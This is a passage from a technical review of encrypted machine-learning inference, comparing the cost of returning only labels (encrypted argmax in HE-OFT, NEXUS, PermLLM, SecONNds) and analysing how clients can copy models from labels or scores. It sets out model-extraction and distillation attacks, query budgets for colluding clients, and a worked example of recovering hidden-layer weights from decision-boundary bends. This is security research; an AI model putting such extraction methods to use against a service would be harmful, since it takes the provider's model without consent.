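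Sharing the key affects a query mainly at the end. Re-encrypting the label takes less than a second even with twenty clients. Each client in the quorum sends a 0.5 MiB share, so the total traffic is 8.5 + 0.5N MiB when all N clients take part. Because the head is encrypted too, the server must multiply two ciphertexts, which takes 39.0 milliseconds instead of the 5.4 needed with one unencrypted factor.

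The one-off overhead is larger. Each client sends 344 MiB to set up the keys, not counting the bootstrapping keys. The clients also use encrypted comparisons to decide whether queries should go through their own adapters or the unmodified backbone. With twenty clients and a hundred classes, this takes almost two hours and 145 GiB of traffic. If t = N, the service also stops for everyone when a single client goes offline.

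### Copying the head from labels

To measure how well returning only labels protects the shared head, Kanpak and colleagues let a participating client attack the service. The client can submit any feature vector, including ones that no real text would produce, and receives one label for each. It then trains a linear classifier on the labelled vectors as a copy of the shared head. They scored each copy by its fidelity, the share of held-out inputs on which it gives the same label as the shared head.

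HE-OFT tests the attack on three text-classification tasks, using three random seeds and both ways of using the adapters. AG-News sorts news articles into four topics, DBpedia has 14 categories, and Banking77 has 77 types of customer request. The attacks must have used unencrypted heads, because 200,000 encrypted queries on Banking77 would have taken one core nearly eleven years. Using them should matter little, since the encrypted service returns the same labels except when the top scores are nearly tied.

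| Task | Parameters in the head | Labels for 90% fidelity | Labels per parameter | Multiple of the 769 score answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 3,072 | 12,000 | 3.9 | 16 |
| DBpedia | 10,752 | 50,000 | 4.7 | 65 |
| Banking77 | 59,136 | 200,000 | 3.4 | 260 |

The number of labels roughly follows the size of the head. For a head with C classes and d features, Kanpak and colleagues fit the rule

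Q ≈ 0.4 × C × d / ε,

where ε is the share of inputs on which the copy disagrees. For 90% fidelity this means about four labels per parameter. An 80% copy needs about 1.5 labels per parameter, and a 95% copy about ten.

The rule also explains why the multiple ranges from 16 to 260. The score attack takes 769 answers however many classes there are, but the label attack needs about four labels for each of C × d parameters. The multiple is therefore roughly 4C for a 90% copy. It would be larger if the label attack had to produce a nearly exact copy, as the score attack does.

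These numbers come from a fairly simple attack. Kanpak and colleagues also tried using half the labels on a binary search for the boundaries before training the copy. The binary search did worse in 13 of 15 comparisons. On Banking77, with 50,000 labels, it reached 67.5% fidelity instead of 75.5%. Each search produces many nearly identical points, which add little to the copy's training. With enough labels, the binary search does better. On AG-News, at 65 labels per parameter, it left 0.41% of labels wrong, compared with 0.72% for the simpler attack.

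A stronger attacker would solve for the boundaries directly instead of training a classifier on points near them. For a four-class head with 768 features, the earlier count shows that this takes about 37,000 labels, with each boundary point located to 16 bits, and gives a nearly exact copy. Under Kanpak and colleagues' rule, a copy that is only 99% faithful would take 123,000 labels. They acknowledge that their figures overstate the defender's protection and are therefore not a sound basis for setting a limit.

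### Queries gained for the time spent

With four classes, the service takes 170 times as long to return a label as to return scores, and the attacker needs 16 times as many answers. The tradeoff improves for the service with more classes, because the number of labels needed for a 90% copy grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the time per label grows with the logarithm of that number. Between 4 and 77 classes, the number of labels needed grows about seventeenfold and the time per label about fourfold.

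The slowness of label queries also hinders the attacker. On one core, 769 score queries take 33 minutes, while 12,000 label queries take about two months. But the attacker in these experiments doesn't need one answer before choosing the next query, so a server with many cores could answer in parallel. If faster bootstrapping cut the time per label to 0.4 seconds, the 12,000 queries would take 80 minutes. The attacker would still need about 16 times as many label queries as score queries, because that ratio depends on what the answers contain, not on how long they take.

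The number of answers the service can safely give each client is a fairer measure of the benefit. If nine of ten clients pool their answers, a service that returns scores would have to stop at 85 answers per client to keep the total below 769. A service that returns labels could give each client about 1,300 answers on AG-News before the group reached 90% fidelity. Whether the higher limit justifies the extra time depends on how many answers an honest client needs.

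### Why the guarantee is a number of queries

Efficient methods for copying the head already exist, so Kanpak and colleagues don't claim that copying it is computationally hard. Most of the work in attacking a deeper network goes into its hidden neurons, which a linear classifier doesn't have. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that any algorithm that can learn a type of model from labels on inputs it generates can also extract a model of that type with the same number of queries. One such algorithm, which they used on two-class linear models, needs a number of labels that grows only logarithmically with the precision.

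A larger head offers little protection, because doubling its size only doubles the number of labels an attacker needs to reach a given fidelity. The service can therefore promise only that a client who receives few enough labels will have a poor copy.

### Setting the allowance when clients collude

Kanpak and colleagues set the query allowance by choosing the fidelity they want to prevent, reading off the number of labels it takes, and dividing by the size of the largest group that can't decrypt. With ten clients and t = 10, that group has nine members. For 90% fidelity, this gives

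- AG-News: 12,000 / 9, or about 1,300 labels per client
- DBpedia: 50,000 / 9, or about 5,600
- Banking77: 200,000 / 9, or about 22,000.

The task with the fewest classes has the strictest limit because its head is the smallest. With fifty clients and t = 50, the AG-News limit would drop to about 245. The limit must also apply for as long as the head is in use, because if it were reset every month, clients could save their old answers until they had enough.

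Lowering t shrinks the largest group that can't decrypt, so each client's allowance can be larger. At t = 5, a group of four could have 3,000 labels each. But any five clients could then decrypt the head together without needing any labels.

Colluding clients have another advantage that the extraction experiment doesn't include. The shared head is a weighted average of the clients' own heads, and each client knows its own contribution. Nine of ten clients can therefore combine their contributions, without sending any queries, and get everything in the shared head except the tenth client's part. If the tenth client holds most of the data for some class, that missing part may account for most of the head's ability to recognize it. The attacker in the experiment starts with no part of the head and learns only from labels, so the measurements describe an outsider better than a large coalition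 of clients. They may apply to an ordinary commercial service, whose customers hold no part of the model, but an attacker there can open more accounts, and no threshold limits how many.

Enforcing the allowance also requires someone to count the queries. An honest server can do this because it sees every query arrive. If t is smaller than N, the clients can't easily check the count, because an attacker can use a different quorum for each query and no single quorum sees the total. Kanpak and colleagues suggest keeping t = N or adding a separate service that only counts queries.

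The server could also falsify some labels at random. In Kanpak and colleagues' tests, this hurt honest clients more than the attacker. On AG-News, at a noise level where the standard method returns the true label 47.5% of the time, the service's accuracy fell to 37.2%, worse than always guessing the most common topic. A copy trained on 100,000 of these answers still reached 77.4% fidelity. The attacker can average out the errors over many answers, but an honest client gets only one answer for each input.

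## NEXUS and PermLLM: the cost of argmax beside a whole network

In HE-OFT, the argmax takes 96 to 99% of a query because the server's only other work is one linear layer. A company that wants to keep its whole network private has to run every layer on encrypted data, so the argmax is a much smaller part of the work. In NEXUS, an encrypted language model, the argmax takes about 6% of the time. In a recent two-party protocol for classifying photographs, it takes less than 1%.

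### NEXUS: the largest of 30,522 scores

*Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents NEXUS, which runs BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, under CKKS. The model scores each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary, and the client receives an encrypted one-hot vector that marks the highest-scoring token. NEXUS withholds the scores because, according to the paper, attackers have used full probability vectors for membership inference.

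Phoenix's method would need one sign evaluation per token. NEXUS instead fills every slot with the largest score. The server rotates the vector by one place and keeps the larger of the two numbers in each slot, using

max(a, b) = (a + b + (a − b) · sgn(a − b)) / 2.

It then does the same with rotations of two places, four places and so on. With the scores 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the first round gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the second gives 0.9 in all four slots. Subtracting 0.9 from each original score leaves zero for the highest score and negative numbers for the rest. A last sign evaluation turns these into 0 and −1, and adding 1 gives the one-hot vector 0, 1, 0, 0.

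For 30,522 scores, this takes 15 rounds and 16 sign evaluations. Each evaluation chains four polynomials of degree 9, and each polynomial uses four levels, so the whole argmax is about 270 levels deep. A bootstrap in NEXUS restores at most 20 levels, so the server must bootstrap roughly once per round.

Zhang and colleagues timed every step for BERT-base with 128 input tokens and for the larger, 32-layer Llama-3-8B with 8 input tokens. They used either 32 processor threads or four Nvidia A100 graphics cards.

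| | BERT-base, CPU | BERT-base, GPUs | Llama-3-8B, CPU | Llama-3-8B, GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores compared | 30,522 | 30,522 | 128,256 | 128,256 |
| Argmax | 54 s | 2.48 s | 110 s | 5.09 s |
| Everything else | 803 s | 34.86 s | 1,098 s | 46.75 s |
| Argmax as a share of the total | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 9.8% |

The paper gives a total of 1,088 seconds for Llama on the CPU, but its times for the individual steps add up to 1,208. The argmax would take a smaller share of Llama's time with a longer prompt, which adds work to every layer but not to the argmax.

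All these times are averages over a batch of 32 inputs, so the argmax for the full batch takes 32 × 54 seconds, or 29 minutes. A client with a single query would wait between 54 seconds and 29 minutes for this step, depending on how well 32 threads can share the work on one input. Kanpak and colleagues compare their own argmax with NEXUS's and cite the 54 seconds, the 32 threads and the batch of 32. These figures match the breakdown in the NEXUS paper, although that paper gives a batch size of 128 for its end-to-end runs. Kanpak and colleagues also say that GPU versions take well under a second, but NEXUS takes 2.48 seconds per input on four GPUs, even averaged over a batch. NEXUS and HE-OFT use similar amounts of processor time. If all 32 threads are busy, NEXUS's 54 seconds amount to 1,728 core-seconds, while HE-OFT's hundred-class label takes 1,713 seconds on one core.

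Bootstrapping accounts for almost all of the argmax time. One of the network's bootstrapping steps takes 127 seconds for 12 layers with three ciphertexts each, or about 3.5 seconds per ciphertext, and another takes 4.25 seconds per ciphertext. At these rates, the argmax's 54 seconds is enough time for 13 to 15 bootstraps, compared with 144 in the rest of the network.

This also explains why NEXUS's speed advantage over Phoenix is smaller than the difference in their operation counts. Phoenix evaluates the sign about 1,900 times as often on this vocabulary, but in the paper's test it took 3,004 seconds, only 56 times as long as NEXUS. Phoenix's comparisons all start from the original scores, so none needs a bootstrap first, and each takes about 0.1 seconds.

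NEXUS's comparison is coarser than the paper states. Its four polynomials of degree 9 have a combined degree of 6,561, so by the slope limit described earlier, a clear answer needs a scaled difference of at least 0.00015, nearly four times the smallest difference Phoenix guarantees. The paper claims a clear sign for differences as small as 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, but the output for a difference that small can't exceed 0.006. If the runner-up is too close to the top score, its entry in the output lies between 0 and 1, and the client can use that value to work out how close the two scores were. The accuracy tests don't show how often this happens, because they use three tasks with only two classes each. A sharper comparison would need more polynomials and more bootstraps, so 54 seconds is probably too low for a service that must return only the label.

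Newer algorithms make encrypted argmax faster. CutMax, by Avitan and colleagues, took 4.6 seconds on one H100, while NEXUS took 5.09 seconds on four A100s for Llama's smaller vocabulary.

### Comparing scores that two parties share

In a two-party protocol based on secret sharing, each score is split into two shares, one held by each party. To compare a with b, each party subtracts its share of b from its share of a, leaving the two with shares of a − b. The sign of a − b is the top bit of the sum of these shares. Each party knows the top bit of its own share, so they only need to find out whether adding the lower bits produces a carry. It does if the number formed by one party's lower bits is larger than a number the other party can compute from its own share. Comparing two private numbers is known as the millionaires' problem, after Andrew Yao's 1982 example of two millionaires who want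 to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

Balla (2025), in *SecONNds*, compares two secret-shared scores with a Boolean circuit that works through them bit by bit. The parties compute XOR gates on their shares without communicating, but for each AND gate they exchange a few bits and use up a triple, a set of shared random bits they prepared earlier. The result of the comparison is also split into shares, so neither party learns which score was larger. They use this result to select the larger score, still in shares, and repeat the process until one score is left. Only the client learns the label.

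Balla tested this on SqueezeNet, a compact network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The whole inference took 3.70 seconds and 420 MiB of traffic. The argmax took 0.01 seconds and 0.11 MiB, or about 0.3% of the time and 0.03% of the traffic. Its share is small because it needs only 999 comparisons, and the network's hidden layers already make far more of the same kind. ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, accounts for 88.7 MiB, and the pooling layers that pick the largest of several neighbouring values account for another 117 MiB.

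The 3.70 seconds exclude the preparation of the triples, which takes another 8.31 seconds per query. *SwiftSNNI* (Batool, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparation often takes more than 70% of the total running time in such protocols. Including it doesn't increase the argmax's share, because at about 73 AND gates per comparison, the argmax uses roughly 73,000 of the 340 million triples.

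Network delay could increase the share, because Balla ran both parties on one machine. Each round of messages has to wait for the one before it. The fastest version of SecONNds takes 4,630 rounds for the whole network, and a version designed for slow connections takes 1,084. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, counted the rounds for argmax alone in two earlier interactive systems, MPCFormer and Puma, and compared them with their own method:

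| Scores | System | Traffic (Mb) | Rounds | Time, local network | Time, 100 Mbps and 20 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | MPCFormer | 1.24 | 101 | 0.09 s | 4.12 s |
| 1,000 | Puma | about 0.80 | about 1,700 | 0.15 s | 6.33 s |
| 1,000 | PermLLM | 0.26 | 4 | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |
| 100,000 | MPCFormer | 110.9 | 153 | 0.78 s | 10.74 s |
| 100,000 | Puma | about 80 | about 2,500 | 1.17 s | 12.88 s |
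| 100,000 | PermLLM | 4.02 | 4 | 0.12 s | 0.20 s |

If SecONNds also needed about a hundred rounds for its argmax, they would make up 9% of the rounds in its low-round version. Over a slow connection, the argmax's share of the total time would then be closer to a tenth than to a three-hundredth.

### PermLLM: showing the client shuffled scores

PermLLM avoids encrypted comparisons by letting the client see the scores in random order. It runs ChatGLM-6B, a language model with about 130,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A third party helps to prepare random numbers in advance but takes no part in answering the query. The model's last layer leaves the client and the server with shares of the score vector, and the argmax then works like this:

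1. The server has chosen a secret permutation of the vocabulary and given it to the helper. The helper has sent two random vectors to the client. It has also sent the server a correction, which is the first vector, permuted, minus the second.
2. The client subtracts the first random vector from its share of the scores and sends the result to the server.
3. The server permutes this vector and its own share, then adds them together with the correction. It now holds the permuted scores minus the second random vector, and it sends this to the client.
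4. The client adds the second random vector and sees every score in shuffled order. It picks the position of the largest.
5. To find out which token that is, the client encrypts a one-hot vector for the position under BFV, a homomorphic scheme for exact integers. This takes about 65 ciphertexts.
6. The server multiplies them by its table of original positions, adds up the products and returns the encrypted result. The client decrypts the token's number, and the server never learns which one it was.

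On a fast connection, PermLLM takes about 3 seconds per token. Its argmax over 100,000 scores takes 0.17 seconds, or about 6% of that time. On the same connection, MPCFormer's argmax takes 4.04 seconds and Puma's takes 6.23, so using either one would more than double the time per token. PermLLM's other layers are fast because they also compute their non-linear functions on shuffled values.

Zheng and colleagues shuffle the scores because a client who collected ordinary score vectors could learn about the model's output layer. They argue that shuffling is secure because the client can't guess the permutation, since even 4,096 elements have more than 2^43,250 possible orders. But after each query the client still knows the winning token, its exact score, and the values of all the other scores, though not which losing score belongs to which token. It can therefore calculate the margin by subtracting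 the second-largest score from the largest.

Shuffling the scores gives no protection when a classifier has two classes, because the client knows which class won and can assign the remaining score to the other. With ten classes, 9! = 362,880 orders of the losing scores remain possible, but some attacks work without the correct order. The untargeted version of PI-Attack uses only the true class's score, which is the largest number the client sees until the label changes.

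Shuffling also does little to prevent a client from copying a linear layer whose input it can choose. Each answer gives an exact equation for the winning class's weights, so d + 1 suitable answers per class recover the layer. For HE-OFT's four-class head, an exact copy would take 4 × 769 = 3,076 answers. A client who saw only labels needed about 12,000 for a copy that was right 90% of the time. Copying is harder in PermLLM because the client can't choose the last layer's input directly.

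PermLLM reveals the shuffled scores to the client because a server that saw them could try possible inputs until one produced the same set of numbers. This protects the client's text but leaves the server's model less protected. If the helper received the shuffled scores instead, and didn't collude with anyone, the client could learn only the label, and the helper would learn margins without knowing which tokens they belonged to.

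### What argmax would add to services that return scores

Most encrypted networks output scores without computing an argmax, so the overhead of adding one has to be estimated. Under CKKS, it depends mainly on the number of tournament rounds, which is four for ten classes and one for two. NEXUS suggests a low estimate of one bootstrap per round, plus one for the final sign. HE-OFT's count gives a high estimate of ten bootstraps per round, minus one from the total. The range is therefore 5 to 39 bootstraps for ten classes and 2 to 9 for two.

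For FHEON's two networks, the argmax adds 5 × 12.2 = 61 to 39 × 12.2 = 476 seconds, assuming 12.2 seconds per bootstrap, the 24-thread figure from *FIDESlib*. For a two-class version of NEXUS, it adds 2 × 4.25 = 8.5 to 9 × 4.25 = 38 seconds, based on the 4.25 seconds derived above. The last row of the table is a 12-layer transformer for DNA sequences from *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). It decides whether a stretch of DNA contains a certain signal, so it has two classes. At HE-OFT's 2.28 seconds per GPU bootstrap, the argmax would add 2 × 2.28 = 4.6 to 9 × 2.28 = 20.5 seconds.

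| Encrypted part of the model | Classes | Time without argmax | Argmax adds | Share of total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer (HE-OFT) | 4 | 2.6 s | 440 s | 99% | measured |
| Small digit network (FHEON) | 10 | 13 s | 61–476 s | 82–97% | estimate |
| ResNet-20 (FHEON) | 10 | 403 s | 61–476 s | 13–54% | estimate |
| BERT-base (NEXUS) | 30,522 | 803 s | 54 s | 6% | measured |
| BERT-base with two classes | 2 | 803 s | 8.5–38 s | 1–5% | estimate |
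| DNA transformer | 2 | 6,683 s | 4.6–20.5 s | 0.1–0.3% | estimate |

The rows come from different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The argmax's share of the total time falls as the encrypted part of the model gets deeper, because its running time depends on the number of classes and the sharpness of the comparison, while every additional layer adds multiplications and bootstraps. In BERT-base, one activation function takes 432 sign evaluations across the 12 layers, compared with 16 for the argmax. The share also falls when the hardware is the same. Zhang, Duan and Lu's tournament added 110 seconds on a single machine, which was 31% of the total for their digit classifier and 5% for their slower CIFAR-10 network.

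Argmax takes a much smaller share of the running time in two-party protocols, because they can compare values quickly. Kanpak and colleagues list CryptPEFT, a two-party system that returns a vision transformer's scores in 2.26 seconds. An argmax as fast as SecONNds's would add about 0.4% to that time, not counting network delay.

Even with a small overhead, an argmax isn't worth adding if the client already sees more than the scores. In the DNA transformer, the server sends encrypted values to the client at every non-linear step, and the client decrypts them, applies the function and encrypts the results again. Galanopoulos and colleagues don't claim to keep the model confidential, because a client can use these values to recover it one segment at a time by regression. Hiding the final two scores would add a few seconds to a run of almost two hours, and the client could still copy the model.

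## A digit classifier cloned from encrypted labels

A client can train a copy of a service's network on the labels it returns, as in the attack on HE-OFT's shared head, even if the network has hidden layers. Training one network on another's answers is called distillation. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) tried it on an encrypted digit classifier in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*. Their best copy reached 88% accuracy after 4,000 labels, compared with 96% for the original. But the attacker already held 1,000 labelled digits, and other researchers have trained networks on that many digits with equal or better results, so the experiment doesn't show that the service's labels helped.

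### Brightening a thousand digits

The target was an example application for Concrete ML, Zama's open-source framework for converting trained networks to run under TFHE. The application uses a two-layer fully connected network trained on 50,000 MNIST images, and it rounds inputs and weights to 4 bits to run under TFHE. The attacker knew the architecture and had 1,000 labelled digits, which a provider might hand out so that customers can test the service before paying.

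The attacker brightens these digits to get more training data. The application's preprocessing subtracts the mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. On that scale, the attacker adds 0.1 to the pixels of all 1,000 images and sends the results to the service, then repeats this with 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0, for ten batches of 1,000 queries. One version of the attack brightens every pixel, and the other only those that belong to the digit.

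The attacker trains ten copies. The first learns from the original digits and the first batch, the second from the original digits and the first two batches, and so on. Chaturvedi and colleagues kept the most accurate copy from each version:

| Pixels brightened | Labels from the service | Images in the training set | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 4,000 | 85% |
| Digit only | 4,000 | 5,000 | 88% |

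The abstract reports 5,000 queries and a 7% loss of accuracy. The 5,000 include the 1,000 digits that the attacker already held, so the service answered 4,000 queries. The drop from 96% to 88% is 8 points, but the introduction gives the copy's accuracy as 89%, which may explain the 7% figure.

The attacker never searches for images that the service misclassifies, although the paper calls the brightened digits adversarial examples. The attacker fixes the whole schedule in advance and could send all ten batches at once, so this is not an adaptive query attack.

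Chaturvedi and colleagues also retrained the original classifier on brightened digits, a common defence against adversarial examples. The copies did slightly better, at 89% in one variant and 90% in the other. This is unsurprising, because a classifier that labels brightened digits correctly gives the attacker better training data.

### What the labels contributed

Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report results for a copy trained on the 1,000 digits alone, so a baseline has to come from other papers. In *Grokfast* (2024), Lee, Kang and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images. It reached 89.8% accuracy, or 91.2% with their training method, even though they chose conditions under which networks learn to generalise late. Convolutional networks, which suit images better, reached 89% with 1,000 labels in *Augmenting Variational Autoencoders with Sparse Labels*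 (2019) and 93.6% in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2014).

All of these match or beat the copy that had 4,000 extra labels, but they come from different networks, and training details matter a great deal with so few images. In a similar experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), a network with unusually large starting weights ended at about 80%. Chaturvedi and colleagues' copy also rounds its inputs and weights to 6 bits, which may have lowered its accuracy. Without the extra labels, it might have scored below 88%. Finding out would require training the same network with and without them.

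The labels probably add little, because the attacker already knows that a slightly brighter 7 is still a 7. If the service returns the expected digit for 96% of the brightened images, a label carries at most 0.37 bits on average, far below the maximum of 3.32. The attacker could have brightened the digits and kept the labels it had, a routine technique called data augmentation. The smallest changes also barely alter the network's input. With 4-bit inputs, the 16 brightness levels are about 0.22 apart on the preprocessed scale, so adding 0.1 moves a pixel by one level or not at all.

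The best copies used three or four batches of labels, and training on more, up to 10,000 labels, didn't improve them. Chaturvedi and colleagues picked the best copy by testing all ten on the original's training set. A real attacker wouldn't have that data and might keep a worse copy.

They also measured the copy's accuracy, which is how often it reads a digit correctly, rather than its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same label as the service. Accuracy doesn't show how much the copy learned from the service and how much it learned from true labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured both for copies of a photograph classifier. One copy gave the same label as the original on 98.4% of the images that the original classified correctly, but on only 21.1% of those it got wrong. Copies of this kind mostly learn the task, which they could learn just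 as well from true labels.

### Whether the service hid its scores

The attacker in this experiment used only labels, but the encrypted service probably returned more. Chaturvedi and colleagues explicitly assume that it returned only labels. According to Zama's *What is Concrete ML?*, the documentation for the release that contained the example, the framework did not support processing a model's outputs under encryption. The documentation for an earlier release states that the client had to do any such processing, and in Zama's sample code the client converts the decrypted result into probabilities. A client of the digit service would therefore most likely have decrypted ten scores and taken the argmax itself.

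Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that scores would make copying easier, but they didn't run the attack with scores for comparison. Their results therefore can't show how much an encrypted argmax would have protected this classifier.

### Why the server can't spot suspicious queries

The paper's stronger argument concerns detection. An operator who can't see the images can't notice thousands of near-copies of the same 1,000 digits, and Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that running a detector on the encrypted images doesn't help either. They consider several published detectors:

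- One stores every query and raises a warning if a new one is too close to an earlier one.
- Another compares the features inside the network with those of normal inputs.
- A third removes noise from the input and measures how much the input changes.
- A fourth runs two models with different training data and checks whether their labels differ.

The server has to read each detector's result. Suppose it wants to know whether two encrypted images x and y are nearly the same. It can compute the squared distance Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² without decrypting anything and compare it with a threshold, getting a 1 for "too close" or a 0 otherwise. But that result is encrypted under the client's key, so only the client, who is the suspect, can read it. Comparing the ciphertexts directly doesn't help, because encryption is randomised and two encryptions of the same image look unrelated.

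The server could still act on a warning that it can't read. If it multiplies the encrypted answer by 1 minus the warning, a flagged query returns zero and any other query returns its normal answer. This would add a distance calculation for every stored query and at least one more encrypted comparison. A client could easily get around it by seeing which queries return zero and adjusting the next ones, or by spreading similar images over several accounts, because the server can't compare ciphertexts under different keys. Honest clients who send similar images would also lose answers.

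A shared key offers another option. In HE-OFT, for example, a quorum of clients could decrypt the warning and leave the query encrypted. The quorum would learn one bit about the query, and the clients would have to agree to that beforehand.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also reject defences that falsify probabilities, partly because an honest-but-curious server must not tamper with its output. That reason seems too strict, since the parties can agree to add noise as part of the computation, as in RobPI. Such defences are irrelevant if the client receives only labels.

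The owner can still test whether a suspect model is a copy, even if the original served only encrypted queries. The owner sends the suspect model inputs close to the original's decision boundaries. A copy should return the same labels as the original more often than an independently trained model would. If the thief runs the copy as an encrypted service, the thief can't recognise the test queries. However, the test may be weak against copies trained on labels if they reproduce as few of the original's mistakes as Oliynyk and colleagues found.

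### What the server can still control

The server can still count a client's queries and charge for them. It has to count inputs rather than ciphertexts, because one CKKS ciphertext can hold several inputs.

Chaturvedi and colleagues doubt that prices deter anyone, because an attacker can recover the money by selling access to the copy. An attacker can also pay people to label the same inputs, so a price stops copying only if it makes the service's labels more expensive than theirs. Honest clients have to pay that price too. A service therefore has little room to raise its price for handwritten digits, which anyone can read, and more for medical images that need a specialist.

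The server can also use encrypted argmax. How much this slows down a distillation attack depends on the data the attacker already has.

### Copies from labels and copies from scores

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. Every paper that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities gave better copies. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) notes that even minor changes to an input change the probabilities.

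In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for an attacker with no real images. The attacker asks the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" each class and trains a copy on 200,000 of these images, using the class names as labels. The attacker then sends some of the images to the service and continues training the copy on the answers. The table gives the copies' accuracy on real images when the original is a ResNet-34.

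| Dataset | Classes | Queries | Copy from labels | Copy from scores | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 81.5% | 88.8% | 93.9% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 1,000 | 70.0% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 150,000 | 60.5% | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 200,000 | 46.0% | 58.5% | 64.6% |

Shi and colleagues also report the baseline that the digit experiment lacks. Their CIFAR-10 copy was at 80.6% before any queries, so 5,000 labels added about one point, while the same number of scores added eight. With 200,000 labels, the copy reached 87.9%, still slightly below the result from 5,000 scores. One passage in the paper gives 87% for 5,000 labels, which contradicts its tables and would make the labels look much more useful. On CIFAR-100, where the copy started at 45.5%, 150,000 labels added 15 points and the same number of scores added 27.

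Labels are far more useful to an attacker who has real images. Oliynyk and colleagues gave their attackers only labels and varied the source of the images. The original was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and the copy was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The figures below show the copy's fidelity on CIFAR-10's test images.

| Attacker's images | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 45,000 labels |
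|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original's training images | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Other photographs of the same classes (CINIC-10) | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Generated by Stable Diffusion | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

A copy trained on 5,000 labeled photographs related to the original's training data was better than one trained on 45,000 labeled generated images. Pretraining on ImageNet also mattered. A smaller network trained from scratch with 1,000 labels reached only 51.0%, even on the original's training images.

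Attackers who use generated images also have trouble judging how closely their copies match the original. In the run with 1,000 labels, the copy agreed with the original on 91.2% of the generated images the attacker set aside for testing, but on 66.3% of real images.

Earlier attacks without real data trained their own image generator during the attack, rewarding it for images on which the copy and the original disagreed. *DiMEx* (2026) notes that the generator produces little but noise at first, which wastes many early queries. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, such attacks usually took millions of queries. With enough queries, labels can nearly make up for the missing scores. The label-only attack in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) produced copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers about as accurate as those from score-based methods. The survey *AI Security in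 the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that more recent label-only attacks save queries by generating images near the decision boundaries and reusing them.

An encrypted service as slow as FHEON would take 23 days of computing to classify 5,000 thumbnails and two and a half years to classify 200,000, although many machines could share the work.

A copy made from labels can also be good enough to help an attacker evade the original classifier. Shi and colleagues trained one with 150,000 labels from a CIFAR-10 classifier and used it to alter images, changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. The original misclassified 70.8% of the images altered with the best method, and preparing them took no further queries. An attack that works directly on the service's labels might need between 1,000 and 10,000 queries per image, so the copy would start to save queries after 15 to 150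 images.

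## Recovering a neural network's parameters from labels

A distilled copy imitates a service's answers without reproducing its weights. Cryptanalysts try to recover the weights, and since 2024 they have shown that labels can be enough. In September 2026, a team completed the first end-to-end recovery from labels on trained networks with several hidden layers. The smallest of these networks has about 13,500 parameters, and recovering them took 5.3 billion labels. Nobody has reported such an attack on an encrypted service, where each label takes far longer to obtain.

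### How scores reveal a hidden neuron

These attacks work on networks that use ReLU. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. The input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own linear function, and neighbouring regions meet where some neuron's sum is zero.

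Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1)

Let u = h₁ + 2h₂, and let the scores be 2u − 6 for class A, u − 1 for class B and 0 for class C. The label is A if u is above 5, B if u is between 1 and 5, and C if u is below 1.

Suppose a client can see the scores and moves its input across the point (1, 2), where h₂ switches on. Before the switch, B's score rises by 1 for each unit of x₁ or x₂. After it, the score rises by 3 per unit of x₁ and falls by 1 per unit of x₂. Subtracting (1, 1) from (3, −1) gives (2, −2), which is twice h₂'s weights, (1, −1). h₂'s sum is zero at (1, 2), so the client can also work out that its bias is 1.

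The client still doesn't know on which side the neuron is active. The functions max(0, t) and max(0, −t) differ only by the linear term t, so they produce the same change of slope. Cryptanalysts call the weights known up to this overall sign the neuron's signature, and they recover the sign in a separate step. Once the client knows the signature and sign of every neuron in the first layer, it can compute that layer's outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the second layer.

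The 2020 attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* used this principle, but the time it needed to find the signs grew exponentially. A method from EUROCRYPT 2024 solved that problem for clients who see scores. Both attacks need very precise scores, because they measure slopes from tiny changes in the input.

### What the decision boundary shows

A client that sees only labels gets B on both sides of (1, 2), so it can't detect h₂ there. It can detect h₂ only where a decision boundary changes direction. In the example, the boundary between A and B follows x₁ + x₂ = 5 where h₂ is off and 3x₁ − x₂ = 3 where h₂ is on, so the boundary bends at (2, 3).

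A bend tells the client less than a change in the scores would. The client can measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend, but not how steeply the scores change across the boundary, so it can't subtract one slope from the other. It learns only that h₂ switches at (2, 3). The boundary between B and C also bends where h₂ switches, at (0, 1). The line through these two points is x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0, which gives h₂'s weights and bias up to a common factor.

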